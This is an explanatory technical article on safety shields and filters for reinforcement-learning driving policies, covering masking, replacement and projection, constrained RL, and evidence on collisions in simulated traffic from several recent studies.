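# Safety shields for reinforcement-learning driving policies: hard motion constraints, slack variables and guarantees

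## What is a safety shield, and where does it sit between the policy and the car?

A safety shield is software that sits between a learned driving policy and the vehicle. At every control step it checks the policy's chosen action against explicit limits on the car's motion, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, and either passes the action on or applies a different one. Control engineers call much the same thing a safety filter. The shield enforces rules that are easy to write down, such as "never get so close that you cannot stop", while the policy learns from experience how to drive smoothly, quickly and considerately, which is hard to specify as rules.

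### The policy and the layers of a driving system

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a traffic simulator, one time step after another. At each step it receives the state, which for a car on a motorway might be its own speed and lane together with the positions and speeds of its neighbours. It picks an action, the simulator moves everything forward, and a number comes back: the reward, high for progress and low for a crash. The policy is the function that maps what the car observes to an action, and today it is nearly always a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return,

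$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this procedure forbids an action. A crash lowers the return, so training makes crashes rarer. But Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that takes the actions it has learned are best is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

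A driving system usually works in layers. A route planner selects the roads. A behaviour layer selects a manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane, changing left or slowing down. A motion layer turns the manoeuvre into either a path and speed profile or a steering angle and acceleration. An actuation layer turns those into steering torque, throttle and brake pressure. Learned policies are used at more than one of these levels. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, found that methods that score every action on a finite list mostly pick manoeuvres, which an ordinary tracking controller then carries out. Methods that output continuous numbers tend to produce steering and acceleration themselves. Some designs train two networks, one for the manoeuvre and one for the controls.

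The level matters because a shield can only check what reaches it. The command "change left" specifies no distance or acceleration, so the shield must either check the manoeuvre as a whole or check the motion after a lower layer has computed it. A system can also have shields at several levels. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an unmanned aircraft with separate monitors for mission planning, waypoints, guidance and the innermost control loop. A car could likewise have one check on lane changes and another just above the actuators. The low position catches the mistakes of every layer above it, but the car may already be crossing the line by the time a bad lane change arrives there as a steering angle. Lecture slides for the University of Washington's *AA598B Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* introduce the filter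 at this low position, where it checks the planner's computed controls in case the planner predicted the other drivers' behaviour wrongly.

### One control step

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 59 metres behind a stopped lorry. It can brake at 8 m/s² at most, and the system runs ten steps per second. At each step, the sensors measure the distance and speed, and the policy uses them to compute the nominal action, which the car would carry out if there were no shield. Here the policy misjudges the situation, and its nominal action is to accelerate at 1 m/s². The shield uses a model of the vehicle to predict the result. If the prediction passes the shield's test, the shield sends the nominal action to the actuators unchanged. If it fails, the shield applies a different action, and the step counts as an intervention. The cycle then repeats with new sensor readings.

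Hobbs and colleagues describe the shield as a function that takes the state and the primary controller's desired action and returns the actual action. Its first priority is to keep the system within its constraints, and its second is to stay as close to the desired action as those constraints allow.

The test cannot simply be "will there be a collision at the next step?" One step from now the car will still be 56 metres from the lorry whatever it does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, and it is going to. They therefore separate the constraint set, the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep things that way for good. For a car heading straight at a stationary obstacle the safe set has a simple formula. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and maximum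 braking $b$, the car is safe when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 30 m/s the right-hand side is 56.25 metres, so the car behind the lorry is safe, with 2.75 metres to spare. But a single step at this speed uses up 3 metres. If the car accelerates as the policy wants, it will be 56.0 metres away at 30.1 m/s and will need 56.6 metres to stop. It would leave the safe set almost two seconds before any impact, and that is the moment at which the shield has to act. (A real shield would add a buffer for delay and sensor error. The example leaves it out.)

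The difficulty is finding a safe set large enough to drive in, since finding just any safe set is easy. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, observe that a robot that never moves is in a safe set, and that prototype self-driving cars used to take the off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap to merge into.

The stopping condition is a hard constraint, meaning that the shield accepts no action that violates it. The shield may violate a soft constraint, but the calculation then includes a penalty. A limit on jerky acceleration is a natural candidate for a soft constraint. A situation is feasible if at least one action satisfies all the hard constraints. If the lorry is 50 metres away and braking is the only escape, the situation is infeasible, because full braking needs 56.25 metres. A shield with only hard constraints then has no action to return. According to Koenighofer and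 colleagues, no shield of any kind can be computed where no safe action exists, and the practical solution is to lower the requirement if possible. Slack variables, which measure how far a constraint has been relaxed, can lower it by a known amount.

### Masking, replacement and projection

There are several ways to stop an unsafe action from reaching the vehicle. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) selects 47 works from 620 search results, all offering hard safety guarantees both in training and in use. It sorts them by what happens to the action into three classes, which have become a convenient vocabulary.

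Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy behind the lorry has four options: accelerate at 1 m/s², hold speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s². The shield removes the first two, and the policy takes whichever of the remaining two it rates higher. In the network, this means setting the probability of each removed action to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. Masking also works for high-level decisions about which manoeuvre to make. If a car is alongside on the left, the shield removes "change left" from the list. Masking requires a safety check on every option at every step, so it suits short lists. Krasowski and colleagues found no earlier version for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, so they proposed a restricted one.

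Under replacement, the policy chooses freely and the shield substitutes a safe action for any unsafe one. Behind the lorry, the shield replaces the request to accelerate with full braking at 8 m/s². The shield needs only one safe action, so replacement may be the only workable option when there is no time to compute the whole set. However, the substitute may be unrelated to the manoeuvre the policy was carrying out. Hobbs and colleagues also mention how a passenger would view a car that intervenes only by braking at maximum capacity.

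Projection replaces the nominal action with the nearest safe one. In the example, that is a deceleration of about 0.7 m/s², which is barely noticeable and just enough to keep the car in the safe set for one more step. But it also puts the car exactly on the edge of the set, where only full braking can keep it there. The smallest correction for this step is therefore not necessarily the gentlest way to stop. Engineers deal with this by using control barrier functions to limit how fast the car may use up its remaining margin, or by looking several steps ahead.

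With one obstacle and one control, the nearest safe action is a matter of arithmetic. With steering, acceleration and half a dozen neighbouring vehicles it takes an optimiser. The standard form is a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints:

$$\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top u + c_i \ge 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

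Here $u$ is the action to apply, $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal action, and each inequality expresses one requirement. The coefficients $g_i$ and $c_i$ depend on the current state. A computer can solve this problem again at every control step. If the nominal action already satisfies all the inequalities, the minimum is at $u = u_{\text{nom}}$ and the shield changes nothing.

Model predictive control (MPC) searches for a short sequence of actions instead of a single one. The controller plans the next few seconds with a model of the vehicle, applies the first action of the plan, and plans again at the next step. In the version Krasowski and colleagues describe, the first action must be as close as possible to the nominal one, every predicted state must satisfy the constraints, and the plan must end in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, which for a car could mean standing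 still in a safe place. If the solver finds no such plan, the car follows the rest of the previous plan until the solver finds a new one.

No single class dominates in driving. Of the 47 works in the survey, 18 deal with autonomous driving: seven use replacement, six masking and five projection. Only two of the 18 include physical experiments. Krasowski and colleagues also tested all three classes on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. None violated the constraints, and replacement earned the highest reward on average. Neither task involves other road users, so the ranking is weak evidence about motorway driving. For driving, they cite one comparison in which masking reached the goal less often than projection, but they suspect this was because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, not because of masking itself.

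### Two traditions

The word "shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct against a written specification. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed attaching an automatically constructed shield to a system to enforce such a specification while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. The method requires a rough finite-state model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about time such as "the car never hits a wall". An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows and the agent replies. It computes all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game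 within those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank as one example. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, for the same reason the car has to brake long before it reaches the lorry. Their shield could sit in front of the learner, where it supplied a list of safe actions, or behind it, where it corrected unsafe ones. These two approaches were later called masking and replacement.

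They also tried it on a toy car, which had to learn to drive clockwise around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved three pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, and a small neural network picked one of eight headings. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and it took two seconds to compute. The unshielded learner improved but was still crashing at the end of the run, even though it was penalized for every crash. The shielded learner never crashed and learned faster. The test had only fixed walls and a single speed, so it showed that the idea works where the rough model fits, but it showed little about traffic. Krasowski and colleagues also note that the offline computation grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which confines the construction to small state spaces, whereas distances and speeds on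 a road are continuous.

Control engineers were already working with continuous quantities. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a human, but the system followed the logic described above, with a monitor, a limit and a backup manoeuvre. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

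Hobbs and colleagues divide such systems into two families that match two of the classes above. The Simplex architecture switches to a trusted backup controller (replacement), while active set invariance filters solve a quadratic program (projection). They also count the reinforcement learning shield as a runtime safety mechanism, one that is active during training. Hsu and colleagues make a similar case at greater length, complaining that separate research communities have sometimes reinvented each other's ideas under different names. Their definition of a safety filter covers all of these methods: it monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure.

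In both traditions, the shield's most valued property is that it does not depend on how the policy works inside. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without verifying the shield again. But the shield needs its own model, one good enough to identify unsafe actions, and Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach.

Researchers still do not fully agree on terminology or on which designs cause chatter, a rapid flicker in the applied control. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, treat safety filters and Simplex as two separate kinds of runtime assurance, and they criticise the filters because online optimisation introduces chatter. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter to switching and recommend optimisation to prevent it. Hsu and colleagues also find chatter in switching filters. They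 trace it to a policy that keeps trying to leave the safe set, so that the shield overrides the policy at one step and releases it at the next.

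## Why do trained driving policies still cause collisions?

Alshiekh and colleagues' toy car kept crashing despite the penalty. Policies with far more training also crash, partly because of what the training maximises.

### A collision penalty is a price

Suppose a risky move gains $g$ over the safe alternative if it comes off, and ends in a collision with probability $p$. Let $C$ be the full cost of the collision, meaning the penalty plus the rewards the car would otherwise have gone on to collect. On average the risky move is worth $g - pC$ more than the safe one, so a policy that maximises expected return takes it whenever

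$$g > pC.$$

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of −50 for a collision and +50 for reaching the destination at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The policy acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward loses nearly a tenth of its value for every second of delay. Suppose the car can cross now and arrive in 4 seconds, or wait for a bigger gap and arrive in 9. These timings are invented, and the example leaves out the reward's other terms, such as those for smoothness and progress. Arriving is worth 33.4 points if the car crosses now and 20.2 if it waits, so crossing now gains $g = 13.2$ points. A crash 2 seconds into the crossing incurs a penalty of 40.9 points and forfeits the 33.4 for arriving, for a total loss of $C = 74.3$. Crossing now therefore has the higher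 expected return at any collision probability below 13.2/74.3, or about 18%.

All of the gain in this example comes from discounting, which makes a policy hurry. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy finished its scenes in 38 steps on average, while a version that they also kept close to human driving during training took 64.

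A higher collision penalty reduces the risk a policy will accept. In the junction example, a penalty of 500 lowers the threshold to 3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes a $C$ of about 13 million, and with a penalty that large, staying out of the junction altogether can become the best-scoring choice. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions this "freezing robot" problem as a consequence of too much caution. Rare risks are also hard to learn about, because the learner's only evidence about $p$ is its own crashes. If the risk is one in a million, a hundred thousand crossings will most likely include no crashes.

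Li, Yu and colleagues keep the penalty the same but train their policy to maximise the mean of the worst quarter of outcomes rather than the mean of all outcomes. In the junction example, this makes each collision count four times and lowers the threshold from 18% to about 4.4%. The policy can still accept some risk of collision if the other rewards are large enough. They add a safety filter because the policy on its own has no formal guarantee.

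*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) makes the collision penalty an input to the network. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at speed $v$ (in m/s) is $k(1 + 0.1v)$, where $k$ is a random number between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver, and the reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25. At 10 m/s, a collision cancels the reward from eight waypoints for a driver with $k = 1$, but from less than half a waypoint for a driver with $k = 0.05$. The same network therefore produces both careful drivers and drivers who largely ignore collisions. This variety is meant to fill the simulator with mixed traffic, and the tests use the highest setting of $k$.

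A penalty also applies only to the behaviour its formula describes. The simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had driven around the line in the oncoming lane.

### Limits on the average trip

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the reward. It assigns a cost $c_t$ to each unsafe event and looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit $\eta$:

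$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \eta.$$

Lagrangian methods multiply the excess cost by a factor and subtract the result from the return. The factor is again a penalty weight for collisions, but the algorithm adjusts it automatically, raising it while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. Constrained policy optimisation restricts each update of the network so that the estimated cost stays within the limit.

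Both methods normally limit an average over whole trajectories. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) set this limit, $\eta$, to 0.1 for most of the methods it compared. If a collision counts as 1 and ends the trip, and there is no discounting, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that always crashes at one junction, provided that no more than a tenth of its trips go through that junction.

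A stricter method, feasible actor-critic, limits the expected future cost from each feasible starting state separately. It needs a different multiplier for each of infinitely many states, so an additional neural network has to supply them. Another option is to set $\eta$ to zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every trip has no cost. In training, however, the algorithm can only estimate that average from a finite number of trips.

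Li, Yu and colleagues tested several of these methods at their junction. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm (soft actor-critic) ended 21.1% of episodes in a collision or another serious violation, compared with 12.4% for the Lagrangian method and 13.6% for feasible actor-critic. The constraints helped, but the per-state version did no better than the average one. Both constrained methods also left the car stuck more often, in 13.1% and 22.1% of episodes respectively, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary algorithm.

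### A finite sample of states

Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Decision and Control*, imposed their constraints on every state from the start and still decided that they needed a shield. In their system, a planner first draws several candidate paths from the road layout, ignoring traffic. A value network estimates how well the car could follow each path among the surrounding vehicles, the system picks the best one, and a policy network computes the steering and acceleration. The constraints $g_e(s) \ge 0$ cover distances to other vehicles and the road edge, as well as red lights. Training minimises the tracking error plus a penalty for violations over the next 25 predicted steps, or 2.5 seconds:

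$$J_{\text{track}} + \rho \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{e} \max\{0, -g_e(s_i)\}^2\Big].$$

The algorithm periodically raises the penalty weight $\rho$. Guan and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ grows without limit, and each round of training comes close enough to its own optimum, the policies converge to the best one that violates no constraint. But an actual training run has to stop, so $\rho$ stays finite. In their run, $\rho$ started at 1 and rose by 10% every 10,000 iterations for 200,000 iterations, ending between 6 and 7.

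A trained policy is only approximately safe, for two reasons. First, a constraint on every point of a continuous state space amounts to infinitely many constraints, but in practice the expectation over states is an average over a finite sample. Second, the theory assumes a network that can fit any function perfectly, which no real network can do.

Training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible states. For a left turn, their state consists of 41 numbers: six for the car, four for each of eight other vehicles, and three for the deviation from the path. With only ten possible values per number, that makes $10^{41}$ combinations. One of the largest training runs in the driving literature, the Gigaflow run described below, has about $10^{12}$ steps. A network does not need to see every combination, because it interpolates between those it has seen, but training does not bound the interpolation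 error.

Guan and colleagues therefore project the policy's output onto the actions that keep the next five predicted states free of collisions. The violation penalty fell to roughly zero during training in simulation, but in their example left turn, the shield still changed the policy's action when the car met oncoming traffic. The shield itself covers only five steps, or half a second, and a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in that time only from 4 m/s or less.

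### Unfamiliar roads and drivers

So far the road and the traffic have been the same in training and in use. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested policies on a new road. They trained 30 policies in simulation, half on a map of a roundabout and half on a map of an intersection, both in Aachen. They ran every policy on both maps without a filter. Each policy drove all the vehicles, 16 at the roundabout and 12 at the intersection.

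Ten policies were trained with each of three safety rewards. The time-to-collision reward penalises a vehicle that would soon hit another if both kept their current velocities, or that comes close to the edge of its lane. The one-step barrier reward penalises an action that would use up too much of the safety margin in the next step. The longer-horizon reward applies the same test to the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle then braked to a standstill along its route.

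| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Longer horizon | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Policies trained with the longer horizon collided less on the unseen map than the others did on the map they had trained on, probably because only the longer-horizon reward penalises leaving the safe set, the states from which the car can still stop in time. But their collision rate still rose almost twelvefold on the new map, where all 30 policies collided. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning alone does not keep policies safe on new maps, and they add a run-time filter.

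In these figures, a collision between two vehicles counts twice, and touching a lane boundary also counts as a collision. Each policy trained on a single map for about two million simulation steps of 0.1 seconds, or around 57 hours of traffic. The experiment is therefore good evidence about narrow training but weaker evidence about training in general.

Violations can also become more frequent when routes and traffic change. When Li, Yu and colleagues switched from mixed routes in moderate traffic to left turns in dense traffic, the violation rate rose from 21.1% to 35.3% for the ordinary algorithm and from 12.4% to 23.1% for the Lagrangian method.

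Other drivers may also behave differently from those in training, a particular concern with self-play, where the policy trains against copies of itself. The plain self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 1.0% of scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars, and in 2.7% when the other cars followed recorded human trajectories. It was at fault in 2.1% of scenes. Some of the other collisions were hard to avoid because recorded cars don't brake in response to other cars. Sisask and colleagues describe a milder failure in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when a car was oncoming. Both cars braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither gave way.

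### Could better training make the shield redundant?

The argument for relying on training is that enough of it can make incidents rare. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without human driving data in a fast simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days of training on one machine with eight graphics processors. In a long test in the same simulator, it averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, they cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. A shield would rarely need to correct such a policy, and could do more harm than good if it sometimes braked unnecessarily.

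More recent work reports that self-play policies can transfer to new maps and to camera images, which answers two common objections to them. In *TerraZero* (2026), a policy trained only on maps from the nuPlan dataset scored 0.733 for realism on Waymo's test, while one trained on Waymo's own maps scored 0.740. That is a much smaller loss than Xu and colleagues found, although realism is a different measure from collisions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that the benefits of self-play carry over to a camera-based benchmark once the perception system has been adapted. The self-play policy scored 14.6 points higher on that benchmark than one trained purely by imitation.

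The 3 million km figure, however, comes from favourable conditions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the noise in the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often, and gave every road user settings that put safety first, so the other drivers were careful copies of the same policy. In 44,097 scenes taken from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions. They attribute all but five to the other simulated vehicles or to scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the five avoidable collisions happened within about 4,400 km, or at least one per 900 km. The gap between the two figures is very wide, although they are not directly comparable and short benchmark scenes may not be a fair sample of ordinary driving.

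Cornelisse and colleagues narrowed the gap between self-play and human traffic by anchoring their policies to only three hours of human driving. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.6% of scenes. The share of those collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchored policies still had 62 at-fault collisions in 10,000 nine-second scenes, or about 25 hours of driving. They had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest scenes, though some of those collisions may have been physically unavoidable.

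Sisask and colleagues tried to build a Gigaflow-style policy for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their policies scored about 30 on CARLA's main set of routes, against 93 for the original Gigaflow policy. Yet the better of their two networks hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as the original did, and lost most of its points on red lights, stop signs and wrong turns. Their networks were ten times smaller and had much less training, so the low scores don't refute the original result. But they do suggest that self-play teaches collision avoidance more reliably than it teaches traffic rules.

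Neither Cusumano-Towner and colleagues nor Cornelisse and colleagues claim to have shown that their results hold on real roads. Even if the rate of one incident per 3 million km were accurate, it would be an average over the states visited in the test, just as the limit $\eta$ applies to an average trip. A shield checks whether the specific action the policy is about to take could lead to an incident, which can't be determined from an average.

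## How does a high-level decision become a motion that the shield accepts?

A lane change takes five seconds or more, during which the car needs dozens of steering and acceleration commands. A shield can check the decision "change left" before other software turns it into commands, or it can check the commands themselves.

### From "change left" to steering and acceleration

*Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how a motorway system developed at Ford carries out high-level decisions. Once a second, the policy picks one of 12 combinations of a speed action (maintain speed, accelerate, brake or brake hard) and a lane action (keep lane, change left or change right). Ordinary controllers then turn the chosen combination into motion.

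The steering controller keeps the car on the centre line of a lane. On a straight road it computes the curvature of the car's path as

$$\kappa = K_y e_y + K_\psi e_\psi,$$

where $e_y$ is the car's distance from the centre line, $e_\psi$ is the angle between the car and the road, and the two $K$s are tuning constants that depend on speed. A lane change uses the same formula. The software switches the target to the centre line of the next lane, so $e_y$ jumps from about zero to a full lane width and the controller steers across. To abandon the change, the software switches the target back. Because the jump would make the car swerve, Nageshrao and colleagues cap the sideways acceleration and how fast it can build up. For a lane 3.4 metres wide and a change lasting six seconds, the caps are 0.54 m/s² and 0.94 m/s³.

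The adaptive cruise control, reused from Ford's production cars, controls the car's speed. During a lane change, it calculates one acceleration for the vehicle ahead in the old lane and another for the vehicle ahead in the new lane, then applies the lower of the two. Once the car has merged, it responds only to the vehicle ahead in the new lane.

Other designs give the policy less or more to decide. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), the policy can request a lane change but cannot choose its direction. A lower layer picks the target lane based on the car's position in its lane and safety indicators for nearby vehicles. In *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the policy outputs a series of target speeds and headings. An MPC controller follows them, and a separate safety layer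 corrects unsafe behaviour.

A network could also output steering and acceleration directly, but that is harder to learn. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, trained the same algorithm with manoeuvres and with direct control on a simple scenario with a braking car ahead. With manoeuvres, it reached its goal in over 95% of episodes after 200,000 steps. With direct control, it never reached the goal in a million steps, and by the end it left the road almost every time. The direct version also had no shield against bad sideways moves, so the use of manoeuvres may not explain the whole difference.

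However, ready-made manoeuvres are slow. Abdelhamid and colleagues removed every scenario that required a lane change in less than 6.5 seconds, because their low-level controller took that long to complete one.

### Checking the manoeuvre or checking the motion

A shield that filters the policy's choice of manoeuvres has to assess the whole lane change in advance. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies such a shield to a lorry, which occupies two lanes at once for part of the manoeuvre. The shield removes a lane change from the policy's options unless three gaps are large enough: the gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane while the lorry is leaving it, the gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane throughout the change, and the gap to the vehicle behind in the new lane at the moment of entry. The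 last check covers only that moment, but a follower that is 5 m/s faster than the lorry closes 25 metres during a five-second change unless it slows down.

The shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead. For each action, it computes the risk of a violation within a set number of steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action, and it allows only actions whose risk is below a threshold. In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. Holding speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the shield blocks "hold speed" at position 3. If every action is too risky, the shield allows only the least risky one. The method requires a model with a finite number of states, a limitation it shares with the early shields from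 formal methods.

A filter that checks a manoeuvre only when the policy chooses it can miss what happens afterwards. Nageshrao and colleagues describe an example in which the policy's car and another car are both travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s). The policy starts a lane change, and two seconds later the other car brakes at about a third of g for three seconds. A rule-based filter, which can only replace the policy's decision with one of a few fixed responses, reacts late, and the cars collide. A filter that corrects the steering and braking commands ten times a second avoids the collision.

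The two filters also require different gaps, though. The rule filter requires a fixed minimum distance plus an allowance for the difference in speed, and the allowance is zero when both cars are travelling at 70 mph. The other filter requires 6 metres plus the distance travelled in one second, or about 37 metres at that speed. The rule filter might have done better with a larger gap, so this one crash doesn't show how much the position of the check matters.

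A check on the motion has a different weakness, because avoiding a collision may require another manoeuvre. The car in the first section, travelling at 30 m/s, cannot stop for a lorry 50 metres away. A shield that can only change the speed therefore has no solution, but the car might still get past by steering into the next lane. Moving sideways by a distance $d_y$ at a lateral acceleration $a_y$ takes $\sqrt{2d_y/a_y}$ seconds. With the 3.15 metres that Nageshrao and colleagues use as their minimum sideways clearance, and an assumed 4 m/s², the move lasts 1.25 seconds. The car covers 38 metres in that time, so it can avoid the lorry if the next lane is free.

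Their filter can find this escape. It solves one QP for passing the obstacle on the left and another for the right, and generally applies the one that needs the smaller correction. If neither has a solution, it brakes as hard as possible. However, such a shield chooses manoeuvres itself, and it compares only the size of the corrections, without considering which side leads to the correct exit.

### The Hybrid Safety Shield

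*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) describes a shield that checks the motion and can also cancel the manoeuvre. It is called the Hybrid Safety Shield because it uses an optimiser for speed and a simple rule for steering. It is meant for connected cars, which exchange their positions and speeds by radio.

Five times a second, the policy chooses one of five manoeuvres: change lane left, change lane right, follow the lane, speed up or slow down. A feedback controller running 15 times a second turns the current choice into an acceleration and a steering angle. Each decision therefore lasts three control steps, and the shield checks all three.

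The speed check protects the gap to the car ahead. The safety margin is

$$h = \Delta x - (\tau v + x_{\text{buff}}),$$

where $\Delta x$ is the gap, $v$ is the car's speed and $\tau$ is the required time headway of 0.5 seconds. At 28 m/s the car has to stay at least 14 metres behind its leader, plus the buffer $x_{\text{buff}}$. The buffer is there because the required distance grows when the car speeds up, so a gap that is just sufficient now could be too short one step later. It can be small: for a car that accelerates at up to 5 m/s², it comes to 17 centimetres.

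The QP corrects the car's speed rather than its acceleration, because in a step-by-step model acceleration changes the speed at the next step but the position only at the step after. A constraint on the next position would therefore not contain the acceleration, leaving the solver nothing to adjust. Hegde and Bouroche convert the requested acceleration into the speed it would produce, find the smallest change to that speed that satisfies the constraint, and convert the result back. The QP assumes the worst-case acceleration for the other car and keeps the controlled car within its engine and braking limits. It also limits the loss of margin to 3.25% per step. With a 2-metre margin, that is 6.5 centimetres in a fifteenth of a second, so the car may approach the one ahead at about 1 m/s.

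The steering rule applies the same kind of test to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. For the car behind, it calculates the required gap from that car's speed. If either test fails, the shield ignores the requested lane change and keeps the car in its current lane. The rule stays active during the manoeuvre, so if a gap becomes too small when the car is halfway across, the shield steers it back to the centre of its original lane.

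Steering back into the original lane may be unsafe, because the car behind in that lane may have moved up in the meantime and the shield does not account for it. The shield considers only the car ahead in that lane and the two cars in the target lane.

Hegde and Bouroche tested the shield in a simulated motorway merge, where cars from a slip road have 100 metres to join the traffic. They trained policies with the shield and baseline policies without it, then evaluated the best policies for 100 episodes.

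| Traffic | Policy | Mean crash count | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (2–6 cars) | With shield | 0 | 28.36 |
| Light (2–6 cars) | Without shield | 6.3 | 27.70 |
| Moderate (4–8 cars) | With shield | 0 | 26.54 |
| Moderate (4–8 cars) | Without shield | 5 | 27.32 |

The crash counts are presumably per 100 episodes, averaged over three training runs. The shield had little effect on speed. Shielded cars were 2.4% faster in light traffic and 2.9% slower in moderate traffic. In the test episodes that Hegde and Bouroche ran during training, the shielded cars' headway never fell below 0.5 seconds, while the unshielded cars often broke that limit.

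The conditions were favourable, since every car had accurate sensors and shared its state without delays or lost messages, and all the cars started at least 50 metres apart. Hegde and Bouroche left out traffic with more than eight cars because heavier traffic might not offer enough chances for a safe lane change. Even under these conditions, zero crashes in 100 episodes is statistically compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3% per episode. The experiment is good evidence that the shield prevents most of the crashes this policy would otherwise cause, but it provides little evidence of how the shield would perform in traffic that includes human drivers.

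### A language model that picks the lane

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the policy. At each decision, the model receives a text description of its task, the available actions, and the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. It then chooses whether to change lanes to the left, keep its lane or change lanes to the right. The model is SmolLM2, which is tiny by current standards, with 135 million parameters. Shu and colleagues trained only its last layer, using reinforcement learning for 40,000 steps. A decision takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with more than ten seconds for DiLu, an earlier system that uses a language model to reason through each situation.

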